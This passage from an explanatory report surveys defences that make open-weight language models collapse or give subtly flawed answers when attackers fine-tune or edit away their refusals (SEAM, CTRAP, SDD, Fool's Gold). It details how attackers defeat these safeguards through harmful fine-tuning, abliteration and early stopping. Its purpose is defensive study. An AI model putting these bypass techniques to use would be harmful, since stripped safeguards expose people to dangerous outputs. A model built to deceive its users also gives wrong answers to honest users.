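- Benign loss: (−0.8) × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0 = +0.08

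The model has become slightly better at harmful answers and worse at ordinary ones by almost as much. If the benign gradient had been (0.8, 0.6), the same step would have lowered the benign loss by 0.08, and the attack would have made the model better at both.

Before releasing the model, the developer trains it to minimise a total of three terms:

*L* = *L*(unlearning) + α × *L*(refusal) + β × *L*(trap)

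The trap term is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposed. In the example it is −0.8. Minimising the term pushes the gradients towards opposite directions.

The unlearning term is the harmful loss with its sign reversed, so minimising it makes the model worse at harmful answers. The attacker then needs more fine-tuning steps, and each extra step does more damage to the model. On its own, this term could ruin the model before release. Wang and colleagues therefore dampen it with a logarithm and add the refusal term, which trains the model to answer harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o.

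Wang and colleagues tested what each term contributes by leaving it out. Without the refusal term, the model was close to guessing. Without the unlearning term, an attack reduced the model's ability less, and without the trap term, hardly at all. The trap term's weight, β, is only 0.01, but when they cut it to 0.0001, a strong attack produced a model that was both capable and harmful.

The trap term is also the hardest to train. To change the gradients' direction, the training program has to calculate how each gradient changes as the weights change. For seven billion weights, a full table of these second derivatives would have about 49 quintillion entries. SEAM instead calculates each gradient at the current weights and again a tiny distance away, and uses the difference. The trap term makes training take about three times as long, but the developer has to do it only once.

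### SEAM on Llama-2-7B

Wang and colleagues trained the protected model on 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples, then attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples it had not seen. They ran each attack for 250 steps and repeated it 20 times. They made the attack stronger by raising the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

Ability is the average accuracy, in percent, on four sets of mostly multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would score roughly 25. Harmfulness is the average score, out of 100, that a classifier gave to the model's answers to harmful requests.

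| Learning rate | Ability, undefended | Ability, SEAM | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 51.7 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.00005 | 50.6 | 42.7 | 77.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.00008 | 49.7 | 39.3 | 80.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.0001 | 49.8 | 25.8 | 78.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.0002 | 50.2 | 26.6 | 79.5 | 0.0 |

The undefended model became harmful and lost almost none of its ability. The protected model stayed below 6 for harmfulness throughout, but the reason depended on the strength of the attack. In the sample answers after an attack at 0.00005, it still refused harmful requests in fluent English. After an attack at 0.0001, it no longer refused anything, but its answers were useless strings of short words such as "the" and "to", mixed with punctuation.

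Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its ability above 30. None of the attacks in their main comparison on Llama-2-7B met both conditions, but three results elsewhere in the paper do:

- The smaller of two Llama 3 models reached a harmfulness of 17.5 with an ability of 40.4.
- The larger one reached 12.6 with an ability of 35.5.
- Llama-2-7B reached 11.7 with an ability of 49.7 after a weak attack that used kinds of harm missing from its SEAM training.

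The two Llama 3 models would have scored about 78 for harmfulness without the defence, so SEAM still helped them a great deal. The third result is more worrying because developers can't include every kind of harm in the training data. The undefended model scored only 27.1 in that test, so the protection was weaker, and the attacker kept nearly all of the model's ability. Stronger attacks with the same data brought harmfulness down to 1.5 or less.

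### Mixing harmful and ordinary data

An attacker can also hide harmful examples among ordinary ones. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6, while the protected model's reached 9.5. The protected model's ability score stayed near 51, so it did not collapse. Wang and colleagues' figures show almost no decline in SEAM's ability as the share of harmful data grows, although they describe a gradual decline.

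The two-weight example suggests why. With one harmful example for every four ordinary ones, the average gradient is

0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.44, 0.48)

A step of 0.1 against the gradient changes the weights by (0.044, −0.048), which lowers the benign loss by 0.064 and raises the harmful loss by 0.044. The benign examples have more influence on the step than the harmful ones, so the model gets better at benign tasks and slightly worse at harmful ones. In real training, however, harmfulness rose a little.

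With equal numbers of harmful and ordinary examples, the average gradient is (0.1, 0.3), and one step lowers both losses by 0.01. The model then gets better at harmful answers without getting worse at ordinary ones, though it improves on the harmful ones only a tenth as fast as with purely harmful data. In this example, any mix with between about 44% and 56% harmful examples lowers both losses. Such a range exists unless the harmful and ordinary gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

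Wang and colleagues' mixing test stopped at 20%. They also tried adding the ordinary loss to the attacker's harmful loss, with a weight of up to 0.2, and got a harmfulness of 9.4 and an ability of 44.6. In the example, a weight that small still raises the benign loss. A real model has billions of parameters, and its gradients change as it trains, so the example isn't enough to predict which mixture would work, but it is a reason to test more evenly balanced ones.

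### Ordinary fine-tuning, restoration and a way round

A false positive here would be a collapse during harmless fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues found no sign of one. The protected model learned to classify film reviews and news stories about as well as the undefended model, and was 1.5 percentage points worse at arithmetic word problems. They also fine-tuned it on 2,000 requests that sound dangerous but aren't, paired with answers from another model. Its ability score was 52.4 afterwards, and it refused fewer safe requests than before. These results are encouraging, but a safety researcher who trains the model on harmful answers to study it would presumably trigger the same collapse as an attacker.

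The collapse is hard to reverse by further training. Wang and colleagues took a fully collapsed model with an ability score of 24.5 and trained it for 50 passes through 10,000 examples. Its score rose to 25.5 with ordinary examples, 24.9 with harmful ones and 25.8 with an even mixture. They conclude that full restoration might cost as much as training a new model, which would put it out of reach of a typical attacker. However, an attacker who downloaded the weights can reload the original file.

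SEAM also gives almost no protection against an attacker who avoids harmful training. In one such attack, the attacker finds a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, and edits the weights to remove it. This succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. Like the crack of *Spyro* that restored the original data in memory, the attack doesn't set off the response. Wang and colleagues reduced the success rate to 36% by combining SEAM with a separate defence that trains the model on more varied refusals.

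SEAM's designers list three limits. The method needs a set of ordinary examples, and nobody knows which set would work best, though mathematics problems worked about as well as general instructions. Attackers may find ways to train a model for a particular harmful task while preserving its abilities. The method has also not been tested on very large models. The largest the designers used had eight billion weights, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. All of these figures come from the designers' own tests, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) gives a less favourable verdict on defences of this kind.

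### CTRAP and the repeated word

SEAM makes the model worse at ordinary tasks but, unlike CTRAP, doesn't set in advance what the model will write once it has collapsed. In Yi and colleagues' example of CTRAP, the collapsed model repeats the word "error" whatever the user asks. They designed CTRAP for companies that fine-tune a model on customers' data, where an attacker can choose the training examples but never gets a copy of the weights.

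Each round of CTRAP training includes a simulated attack:

1. The training program calculates the harmful gradient at the current weights.
2. It works out where the weights would be after one step of harmful fine-tuning.
3. It measures how close a model with those weights would be to repeating the chosen word in ordinary conversations.
4. It adjusts the real weights so that the simulated model would be closer to collapse, while the real one keeps giving safe and helpful answers.

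The measure in the third step, the collapse loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the chosen word at each position in its answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 11.5 if *p* is 0.00001, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 0.01 if it is 0.99. A low value therefore means that the model writes almost nothing else. If θ stands for the weights, the developer minimises

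alignment loss at θ + λ × collapse loss at (θ − α × harmful gradient)

The first term keeps the published model useful and safe. The second applies only to the simulated weights, so the total loss can be low even though the released model has not collapsed. λ scales the second term, and α sets the size of the simulated step.

The simulated step has to be the right size. In a test with 100 harmful examples, the harmful score (the percentage of answers that a moderation model judged harmful) was 2.2 with a step size α of 0.1, 12.2 with 0.01 and 10.5 with 1. Yi and colleagues think that a step of the wrong size doesn't resemble a real attack closely enough for the trap to work.

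The researchers tested the finished method, CTRAP, on Gemma2-9B, a Google model. With 100 harmful examples, even the undefended model scored only 7.1, and CTRAP lowered this to 2.7. With 500, the undefended model scored 65.5 and the model with CTRAP scored 11.3. When the attacker mixed harmful examples with ordinary ones, making up to a quarter of the total harmful, the score with CTRAP never exceeded 3.3, compared with 28.4 without it.

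CTRAP held the score at about 2.5 for up to 300 purely harmful examples, but the score rose to 7.2 with 400 and 11.3 with 500. If a larger attack always caused a more complete collapse, the score should have fallen. Yi and colleagues' main tests stopped at 500 examples, so they don't show whether the score would have kept rising or the model would soon have collapsed completely.

The protection had little effect on honest customers' results. Averaged over three models, accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was within a percentage point of that of the undefended models on each of three tasks. Training the protection took 2.8 times as long as normal safety training, but it doesn't slow down customers' later fine-tuning.

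### SDD and the irrelevant answer

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a model to respond to harmful requests with well-written answers to a different question, whereas the other two methods teach it to refuse such requests before an attack. A request for help with violence might get instructions for making coffee. They paired about 8,000 harmful requests with randomly chosen answers from high-quality datasets, and used a second model to replace any answer too closely related to the request. The training is ordinary fine-tuning, with no simulated attack or second derivatives.

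SDD is expected to work because training a model to give harmful answers makes its earlier answers less probable. In a normal safety-trained model, those earlier answers are refusals, which the attacker wants to remove. A model with SDD has instead learned to give good answers about coffee or novelists, so the attack makes it less likely to produce good writing in general.

Chen and colleagues support this with a proof about a much simplified model. The proof shows that harmful fine-tuning can reduce general ability under certain conditions, but it does not show that training a real language model meets those conditions. The case for SDD therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

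On the chat version of Llama-2-7B, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 47.0% to 29.3% after harmful fine-tuning but rose to 49.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues don't give the matching result for an undefended model, so these figures alone can't show that SDD caused the fall. It probably did, since the undefended models in Wang and colleagues' tests kept nearly all their ability after harmful training, although the attacks were different.

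After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, 80% of the undefended chat model's answers received the worst possible harm score, while none of the SDD model's did. Chen and colleagues point out that the SDD model's answers could still have been harmful, because this measure counts only answers with the worst score. Before any attack, SDD's average harm score was 2.14, about twice the undefended model's 1.06, perhaps because the judge rated irrelevant answers as worse than refusals.

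An irrelevant answer can also confuse an honest user whose request the model has mistaken for a harmful one. In a variant of SDD, these answers begin with a fixed statement that the model is refusing and that what follows is not a sensible answer. This variant resisted attacks about as well as the original. Both versions disguise the model's answers to harmful requests before an attack, but they are meant to make the model lose ability afterwards. Other designs instead train an attacked model to give convincing false answers.

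### How sudden is the collapse?

None of the three AI designs fails as cleanly as a program that divides by zero. In one published sample answer, an attacked CTRAP model wrote a few ordinary words before repeating "error". The attacked SDD model still scored slightly above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU.

SEAM provides the best evidence on how the loss of ability builds up, because Wang and colleagues also tried long attacks with very small steps. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough measure of the total amount of training:

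| Learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps | Ability | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2,500 | 0.0025 | 45.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.00005 | 250 | 0.0125 | 42.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.000005 | 2,500 | 0.0125 | 40.5 | 9.7 |
| 0.000001 | 12,500 | 0.0125 | 39.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.00008 | 250 | 0.02 | 39.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.0001 | 250 | 0.025 | 25.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 50,000 | 0.05 | 25.7 | 0.0 |

The three attacks with a product of 0.0125 left the model with similar abilities, although one took 50 times as many steps as another. The damage depends mostly on the total amount of training, so an attacker can't avoid the collapse just by training gently. If they stop early, the model keeps most of its ability but still gives few harmful answers.

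The decline is slow at first and then steep. Ability fell by 11.5 points, from 50.8 to 39.3, as the product rose to 0.02, and by more than 13 points between 0.02 and 0.025. Qwen2.5-7B, another model that Wang and colleagues tested, dropped from 50.6 to 28.3 between two neighbouring learning rates. Each figure comes from the end of a separate attack, so the decline during a single attack might be smoother or more abrupt.

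The collapse of such a model is therefore only partly immediate. A single harmful step does little, and a weak attack may never cause a full collapse. But none of the designs deliberately delays the failure the way Tan and colleagues' corrupted pointers did. If the attacker stops at any step and tests the model, the ability lost so far is already missing.

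## Does a model's collapse tell an attacker where the defence is?

An immediate crash is a weak tamper response because an attacker can follow it back to the check. A model that starts repeating "error" during harmful fine-tuning also fails in plain view, so it might seem to have the same weakness. The argument would run like this:

1. A visible failure gives an attacker information.
2. In a program, that information leads back to the check.
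3. A model's collapse is a visible failure.
4. So the collapse should lead back to the defence.

The conclusion doesn't hold for self-destructing models because, unlike programs, they have no separate check that an attacker can find and remove. Their collapse is still useful to an attacker because it shows whether an attempt is working, but it doesn't show where the defence is.

### How easy is a collapse to see?

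Anyone who reads a fully collapsed model's answers will notice the collapse at once, but an attacker who watches only the training loss may miss it. This loss measures how well the model fits the harmful examples, and in a self-destructing model it can keep falling while the model gets worse at everything else. To notice the damage, the attacker has to test the model in some other way, even if only by asking it a few ordinary questions.

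Harmfulness scores can mislead in the same way. For *TamperBench*, a benchmark of how well open-weight models withstand tampering, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the training settings that made each model most compliant with harmful requests. When the search ignored general ability, it sometimes chose settings that badly damaged the model. Qwen3-8B, for example, dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. The researchers therefore counted an attack as successful only if the model's score fell by no more than a tenth.

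Aggressive training can also ruin an ordinary model, as it did Qwen3-8B, which had no added defence. An attacker who sees a model collapse may therefore not know whether they triggered a defence or trained too hard. The professional testers whom Ceccato and colleagues studied faced a similar uncertainty, since a crash could come from either a hidden protection or a tool that had reached its limits.

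CTRAP's collapse is easier to recognise. Overtrained models can produce all sorts of nonsense, but an attacker who knows the research will probably guess why a model answers every question with "error". They can then read the CTRAP paper and look for published attacks on the method. This is a disadvantage, but the collapse only reveals which defence the developer used, not where it is in the weights. CTRAP works with any fixed word, so a developer could choose a less obvious one.

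### Why there is no check to cut out

Some AI systems do have a protection that an attacker can remove, just as they could remove a check from a program. *Self-Destructing Models* gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose safety filter scanned each finished picture and replaced offensive ones with a blank image. The filter was separate from the model, so users could remove it by deleting a few lines of code, and a Reddit tutorial promised to show how in five seconds.

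SEAM, CTRAP and SDD add nothing comparable. Their defence lies in how the model's abilities change when training changes the weights. The weights contain no instruction that checks whether someone is training the model, no hidden flag, and no branch that leads to a failure. An attacker who halted a collapsed model just as it wrote "error" would see the same kinds of multiplication and addition that produce every other word.

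The two-weight example used earlier to explain SEAM shows why this makes removal difficult. A step of harmful training moved only the first weight, which lowered the harmful loss and raised the benign loss. If an attacker traces the damage to that weight and holds it fixed, the damage stops, but so does the harmful learning, because small changes to the second weight don't affect the harmful loss. A cracker can delete a game's licence check and keep the game because the two are separate lines of code, but in this example the harmful learning and the damage both come from changing the same weight.

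The example shows that an attacker who found the weights responsible for a collapse would still need to separate the trap from the abilities around it. Real models are much less tidy than the example, so it doesn't prove that this separation is impossible.

An experiment on ordinary refusal suggests that location means something different in a model than in a program. Language models process text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used harmful fine-tuning to stop six models from refusing, then looked for the layers responsible. They ran each damaged model alongside the original and replaced the damaged model's internal values with the original's, one layer at a time. Replacing the values in early layers had little effect, but at a certain depth the model began to refuse again.

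To defend the models, the researchers froze every layer up to that depth, so that training could not change them, and repeated the attack. All six models still stopped refusing almost completely. The depth at which the original model's values restored refusal also moved. In Llama-3.1-8B, it went from about halfway up the stack to near the top. Freezing was more useful when only a few harmful examples had got into the training data by accident.

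Lee and colleagues studied defenders trying to protect refusal, not attackers trying to remove a collapse trap, so their results support the argument only indirectly. They found a place in the model where they could restore a behaviour, but holding that place fixed did not preserve the behaviour. An attacker who managed to link a collapse to particular layers might likewise find that this doesn't help them remove the trap.

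Attackers can already defeat SEAM by removing the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusal. This takes away the refusals but leaves the trap in place. Attackers can find the direction in a working model, without causing a collapse. The attack shows that a model's weights can contain removable parts, but the collapse doesn't help anyone find them.

### What an attacker gains from seeing a failure early

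An attacker can learn more from the collapse about whether the attack is working than about where the defence is. Someone who holds the weights can test the model during training, see that it is failing, stop, and restart from a saved copy of the original. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker with this access, who can adjust the learning rate and other settings to suit the model.

Suppose an attacker tries 20 versions of an attack, each of which takes 1,000 training steps, and all of them fail. If the attacker tests the model only at the end of each run, the 20 runs take 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 steps. If the attacker can see by step 100 that a run is failing, and stops it there, the 20 runs take 20 × 100 = 2,000 steps. If the last version works instead, the total with early stopping is 19 × 100 + 1,000 = 2,900 steps.

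The size of the saving depends on how early the failure shows:

| Step at which the attacker stops each run | Total for 20 failed runs | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 steps | 90% |
| 500 | 10,000 steps | 50% |
| 800 | 16,000 steps | 20% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 steps | None |

Step 100 may be optimistic for SEAM. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, the damage depended mainly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and the steepest fall came late. If the learning rate stays constant and the same pattern holds within a single run, a model that collapses only at the end of the run would have lost about 8 to 12 points of ability by halfway. At that point it might still refuse harmful requests in fluent English. An attacker with a good ability test could notice the decline, but one who only read a few answers might not notice until the last fifth of the run.

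A refusal halfway through a run also doesn't mean that the run will fail, since the attack may only need more time. A drop in the model's ability is a better reason to give up, because the attacker is losing what they wanted to keep.

*Self-Destructing Models* offers a way to express this cost. It treats the attacker as someone who searches through a set of training procedures, *F*, for one that works. Let *C*(*F*, θ, *p*) be the computation needed to try procedures on a model with weights θ until one of them reaches performance *p* on the harmful task. An ideal defence would satisfy

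*C*(*F*, θ protected, *p*) ≥ *C*(*F*, θ random, *p*)

Adapting the protected model should take the attacker at least as many resources as starting with random weights. The resources counted include those spent on failed runs, so a visible collapse reduces the total by letting the attacker abandon those runs sooner. The paper defines this measure but leaves its analysis to future work. Its experiment instead gave the attacker 50 training attempts and measured how well the best one did.

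For small models, the training steps an attacker saves through early warning may make little difference. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) ran 324,000 training steps of attacks for one academic study, *A Few Steps Further*, mostly on models with seven or eight billion weights. A group that can run that many will hardly be deterred by 20,000. Early warning should matter more for the largest open-weight models, where each step takes far more compute.

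No study appears to have measured how much attackers gain from seeing a collapse, so the claim that it helps them rests on reasoning. TamperBench comes close, because it automatically tried 40 combinations of settings for most pairs of model and attack, then kept the most harmful resulting model that had not lost too much ability. An attacker would use the success signal in the same way, and the damaged Qwen3-8B shows what can happen to one who ignores it. But Hossain and colleagues were not trying to measure the signal's value, and that model had no trap in it.

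A direct test would give two groups of attackers the same protected model and budget, but let one group measure the model's ability throughout training and the other only at the end of each run. The difference in how many steps the groups needed to get a harmful and capable model would show how much the signal helps attackers.

### Customers who never hold the weights

Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for fine-tuning services. The company runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers, so the customer can only send it prompts and cannot measure or copy its weights.

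How much the customer sees during training depends on the service. If the company delivers only the finished model, a customer who makes 20 failed attempts pays for all 20,000 steps, because they learn that each attempt failed only after its run has finished.

A provider that keeps the weights can also cut off malicious users at any time, as *Self-Destructing Models* points out, though it has to monitor use to find them. Hossain and colleagues add that a provider can intervene during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards, whereas nobody can enforce either measure on people who have downloaded the weights. An attacker may be able to open another account, much as a banned player can buy a game again, but each account adds cost and some risk of discovery.

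In this setting, the collapse is also useful to the defender. Before delivering a model, the company can ask it a few ordinary questions, and withhold it if it answers "error" to all of them. A collapse would be a good reason to investigate, because ordinary fine-tuning in Yi and colleagues' tests left accuracy close to that of undefended models. But unsuitable settings can also ruin a model, so a collapse wouldn't prove bad intent. The company should inspect the customer's data before accusing anyone.

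These advantages last only as long as the company keeps control of the weights. Meta gave its first Llama models only to people who accepted its terms, but someone soon leaked the weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. If a model protected by CTRAP leaked, attackers could keep a copy and test it as often as they liked. Yi and colleagues did not design CTRAP for that situation.

### When the collapse does not come

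The argument so far depends on harmful fine-tuning ruining the model, but Zloczower and colleagues found that it often doesn't. In those cases, the attacker has no failure to learn from, but doesn't need one because they already have a working harmful model.

Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences by their main purpose. Twelve are meant to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three, SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, are meant to make that learning destroy the model's general ability. In either case, the developer has to plan for a limited kind of attack. CTRAP, for example, simulates a single step of harmful training. The developer can't change the weights after releasing them, while the attacker decides how long to train. The researchers argue that enough training can move the weights beyond the region where the defence works.

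They tested six of the defences, including CTRAP and SDD, on four models. They attacked each of the 24 defended models separately at three different learning rates, for 72 runs in total. The attacks used far more than 500 harmful examples, the maximum in Yi and colleagues' main tests. A judge model scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how useful the answers were for harmful requests. Ability was the average accuracy on the same four question sets that Wang and colleagues used.

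Harmfulness was higher at the end of all 72 runs than at release, by 0.372 on average. The smallest increase was almost nothing, at 0.022, and the largest was 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference to final harmfulness, which was between 0.515 and 0.527 for the six defended models and 0.528 for the undefended one.

Ability didn't follow one pattern, as these runs at the highest learning rate show:

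| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The result for CTRAP on Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights, counts most against the idea of self-destruction. The attacker's training made the model very harmful but lowered its ability score by only 0.073, leaving it far above guessing. CTRAP itself had already lowered the score by more than that, 0.090 from the undefended model's 0.664. Honest users would get this less able model even if nobody ever attacked it.

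Vaccine and VAA are two of the twelve defences that try to prevent harmful learning. Llama-2 with Vaccine gained ability under attack. Qwen3 with VAA ended near the level of guessing, much closer to the intended effect of a self-destructing model, although VAA's designers were trying to preserve safe behaviour. Zephyr with VAA was the clear exception to the general failure, since its harmfulness stayed low at all three learning rates, but the defence had already removed more than a third of the model's ability before the attack began.

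The 72 runs are not fully independent, because they all used the same harmful data. Each used one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Another seed might have given a different result, especially where harmfulness rose only slightly. The ability test had just 600 questions, and the researchers had already used it to choose the settings for some of the defences. They also had to adapt the original code to new models, so CTRAP's designers might have protected Zephyr better. Still, CTRAP's failure on Zephyr was too large for small differences in scoring to explain.

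TamperBench gives a similarly poor result for SDD. Hossain and colleagues protected three models with SDD and averaged the harmfulness scores from a range of malicious attacks. For two of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the averages were within 0.04 of those for the undefended models. The benchmark accepted only attacks that preserved most of the model's ability, so few would have qualified if SDD had reliably ruined the attacked models. The researchers used their own implementation with the settings from the original SDD paper, so better settings might have helped.

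The wider benchmark covered 21 open-weight models, five of which had other added defences. At least one attack on each model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 while preserving the model's ability. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to attack as those with eight billion. One defence, TAR, lowered the highest harmfulness score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the protected model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original.

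Neither TamperBench nor Zloczower and colleagues tested SEAM, which uses opposed gradients rather than CTRAP's simulated step. However, Russinovich (2026) reports in *Fool's Gold* that later work has broken SEAM too.

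## Can a model give wrong answers instead of collapsing?

If a model collapses, the attacker can tell that the attempt is failing. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, Microsoft Azure, August 2026) tests a response that is harder to notice. The released model refuses dangerous requests and answers ordinary ones. If someone edits the weights to remove its refusals, it answers dangerous requests fluently and confidently, but many of the answers contain an error that makes them fail.

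A harmless equivalent would be a bread recipe that gives sensible quantities and a sensible oven temperature but tells the baker to dissolve the yeast in boiling water, which kills it. A beginner would follow the recipe and might blame the flour when the dough didn't rise.

The method assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals. This is realistic because abliteration, the weight edit that removes them, takes minutes on home hardware, and edited copies of almost every popular open-weight model appear within days of release. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* also says that people can probably remove the guardrails from any open-weight model.

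### Bait files, honeywords and false messages

Feeding an intruder false information is an old idea in computer security. In August 1986, someone broke into the computers of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. Stoll's *Stalking the Wily Hacker* describes how the laboratory let the intruder stay, printed out what he did, and took nearly a year to trace him. Stoll also planted dummy files to attract the intruder's interest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Document-Seeding Tactics Echo Decades-Old Hacker-Hunting Trick*. In January 1991, an intruder tried to get the password file from AT&T Bell Laboratories. Cheswick sent a false one and then watched the intruder for several months, according to his paper *An Evening with Berferd*.

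Security researchers call a decoy computer of this kind a honeypot. It is usually used to detect or study attacks, since honest users have no reason to touch it. A post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, traces the idea for Tripwire, a tool that detects altered files, to an earlier program that monitored bait files.

Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, applied the idea to stolen passwords. A website would store 20 passwords for each user, only one of them real. A separate server records which one is real and raises an alarm if anyone logs in with a decoy. A thief who can't tell them apart has a 5% chance of picking the real password without setting off the alarm, and a one in 400 chance of doing so for two accounts in a row. Das and Kundu (2025), in *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security*, point out that major login systems had still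 not adopted honeywords more than a decade later.

Honey encryption resembles *Fool's Gold* more closely, because it removes the success signal. Suppose a thief has an encrypted credit card number and tries every likely password. With ordinary encryption, a wrong password produces random characters. The chance that these happen to be 16 digits is less than one in 10²², so the thief recognises the right password at once. *Honey Encryption*, by Juels and Ristenpart, describes a scheme in which every wrong password produces a plausible card number, so the thief can try them all and still not know which number is real.

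Juels and Ristenpart also identified two weaknesses that reappear in *Fool's Gold*. The protection fails if the attacker has other information about the message, and an honest user who mistypes the password may get a false message without realising it.

Some recent systems use deception to protect AI models that a company runs on its own servers. *HoneyTrap* (2026) uses a group of AI agents to mislead people who try to talk a model out of refusing, and *HoneyRoute* (2026) diverts suspicious traffic to a decoy model. Neither defense comes with downloaded weights, so Russinovich had to put the deception into the weights themselves. The developer then gets no alert about tampering, because a file of numbers can't send one.

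### Training against a simulated attack

Russinovich started with hazardous chemical and biological requests that the original model always refused. He removed the model's refusals, recorded its answers, and had it rewrite them with one critical detail falsified. The rewritten answers kept the original tone, format and length, and contained no warnings or signs of doubt.

The next step was to make the model give such answers only after an attack. At each training step, the program uses two versions of the model, the intact one and one with its refusals removed by a simulated attack. It trains the attacked version to give false answers and the intact version to behave as before. Both versions depend on the same weights, so each adjustment has to serve both purposes. The program recomputes the simulated attack every 100 steps because the model changes as it trains.

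In the first stage, the program minimises a total of three terms:

*L* = *L*(decoy) + *L*(refusal) + 2 × *L*(drift)

The decoy term is low when the attacked model gives a high probability to the false answers. The refusal term is low when the intact model gives a high probability to its original refusals. The drift term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the intact model's word probabilities on ordinary requests have moved from the original model's, and it is zero if nothing has changed.

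Suppose the original model chooses between two words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04

If they become 0.5 and 0.5, it is about 0.51. The penalty is therefore small for slight changes and grows quickly for larger ones.

The first stage takes 300 steps and leaves many usable answers, because the model still has the correct knowledge and can write answers that the training data did not cover. In the second stage, the program attacks the current version of the model and collects 16 answers to each training request. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judges which ones would fail. The program then trains the attacked state to prefer the flawed answers to the usable ones, while the refusal and drift terms keep the intact state stable. It repeats this process for up to eight rounds, stopping early if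 there are no further gains or if the intact model becomes too unhelpful with harmless requests.

Both stages are necessary. Without the first, only 4.7% of the attacked model's answers had fatal flaws, compared with about 3% for an undefended model. The model could not learn to prefer a kind of answer that it almost never gave. With the first stage alone, roughly 20 to 40% of answers had fatal flaws.

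The second stage also began to favour flawed answers with telltale wording that an attacker could have learned to recognise, so Russinovich had to exclude those answers from the preferred examples.

To test whether the simulated attack mattered, he trained two versions of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, to begin answers with a harmless marker, "ABLITERATED!". One version learned the marker in the simulated attacked state and the other in the ordinary state. He used the same terms to protect normal behaviour in both. He trained each version three times and tested it on 101 new requests, before and after a separately prepared attack.

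| Marker training | Marker before the attack | Marker after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| With the simulated attack | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Ordinary | 78.31% | 0.14% |

The attack switched the marker on in one version and off in the other. The two versions differed only in the state in which they learned the marker, so this is strong evidence that simulating the attack ties a behaviour to the attack. However, this test used only one model, and a fixed marker is much easier to learn than a convincing false answer.

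### Results on eight models

Russinovich then trained the full defence into eight models and ran a fresh attack on each. A model passed if at least 40% of its answers to hazardous requests it had not seen in training contained a fatal flaw, and if its normal behaviour stayed within set limits. A flaw counted as fatal if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why.

| Model | Fatal flaws, defended | Fatal flaws, undefended | Difference in points |
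|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (failed) | 20.2% | 13.6% | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8% | 13.0% | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.1% | 9.8% | 41.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 61.7% | 6.4% | 55.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 65.4% | 6.9% | 58.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.6% | 45.2% | 27.4 |
| gemma-4-31B | 85.7% | 1.8% | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.9% | 18.6% | 71.3 |

Seven models passed. With the defence, between 51 and 90% of their answers had fatal flaws, 27 to 84 percentage points more than without it. Some models make many such mistakes even without the defence. Nearly half of gpt-oss-20b's answers were already fatally flawed, so the defence accounts for only part of its 72.6%.

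The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. An expert in the field reviewed 140 answers without knowing how GPT-4.1 had rated them, and could not decide on 39. The expert confirmed 85.7% of the fatal verdicts, but also found fatal flaws in about 40.4% of the answers that GPT-4.1 had passed. If those rates hold for every model, each additional fatal verdict represents, on average, only 0.857 − 0.404 ≈ 0.45 additional answers with a real fatal flaw, which cuts the estimated benefit to a little under half. The defence still had a clear effect, but the differences in the table are probably too large.

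The intact models kept most of their normal behaviour. They refused hazardous requests almost as often as the originals, and none lost more than two points on arithmetic word problems. However, they became less forthcoming with harmless requests. Among the models that passed, a score for how much they withheld rose by 0.6 to 9.2 points out of 100, where the limit was a rise of 10.

Even without an attack, the modified gpt-oss-20b gave a specific wrong detail about five percentage points more often than the original when asked about harmless laboratory procedures. This is a kind of false positive, because someone using the model for legitimate work would get more wrong answers without having tampered with anything.

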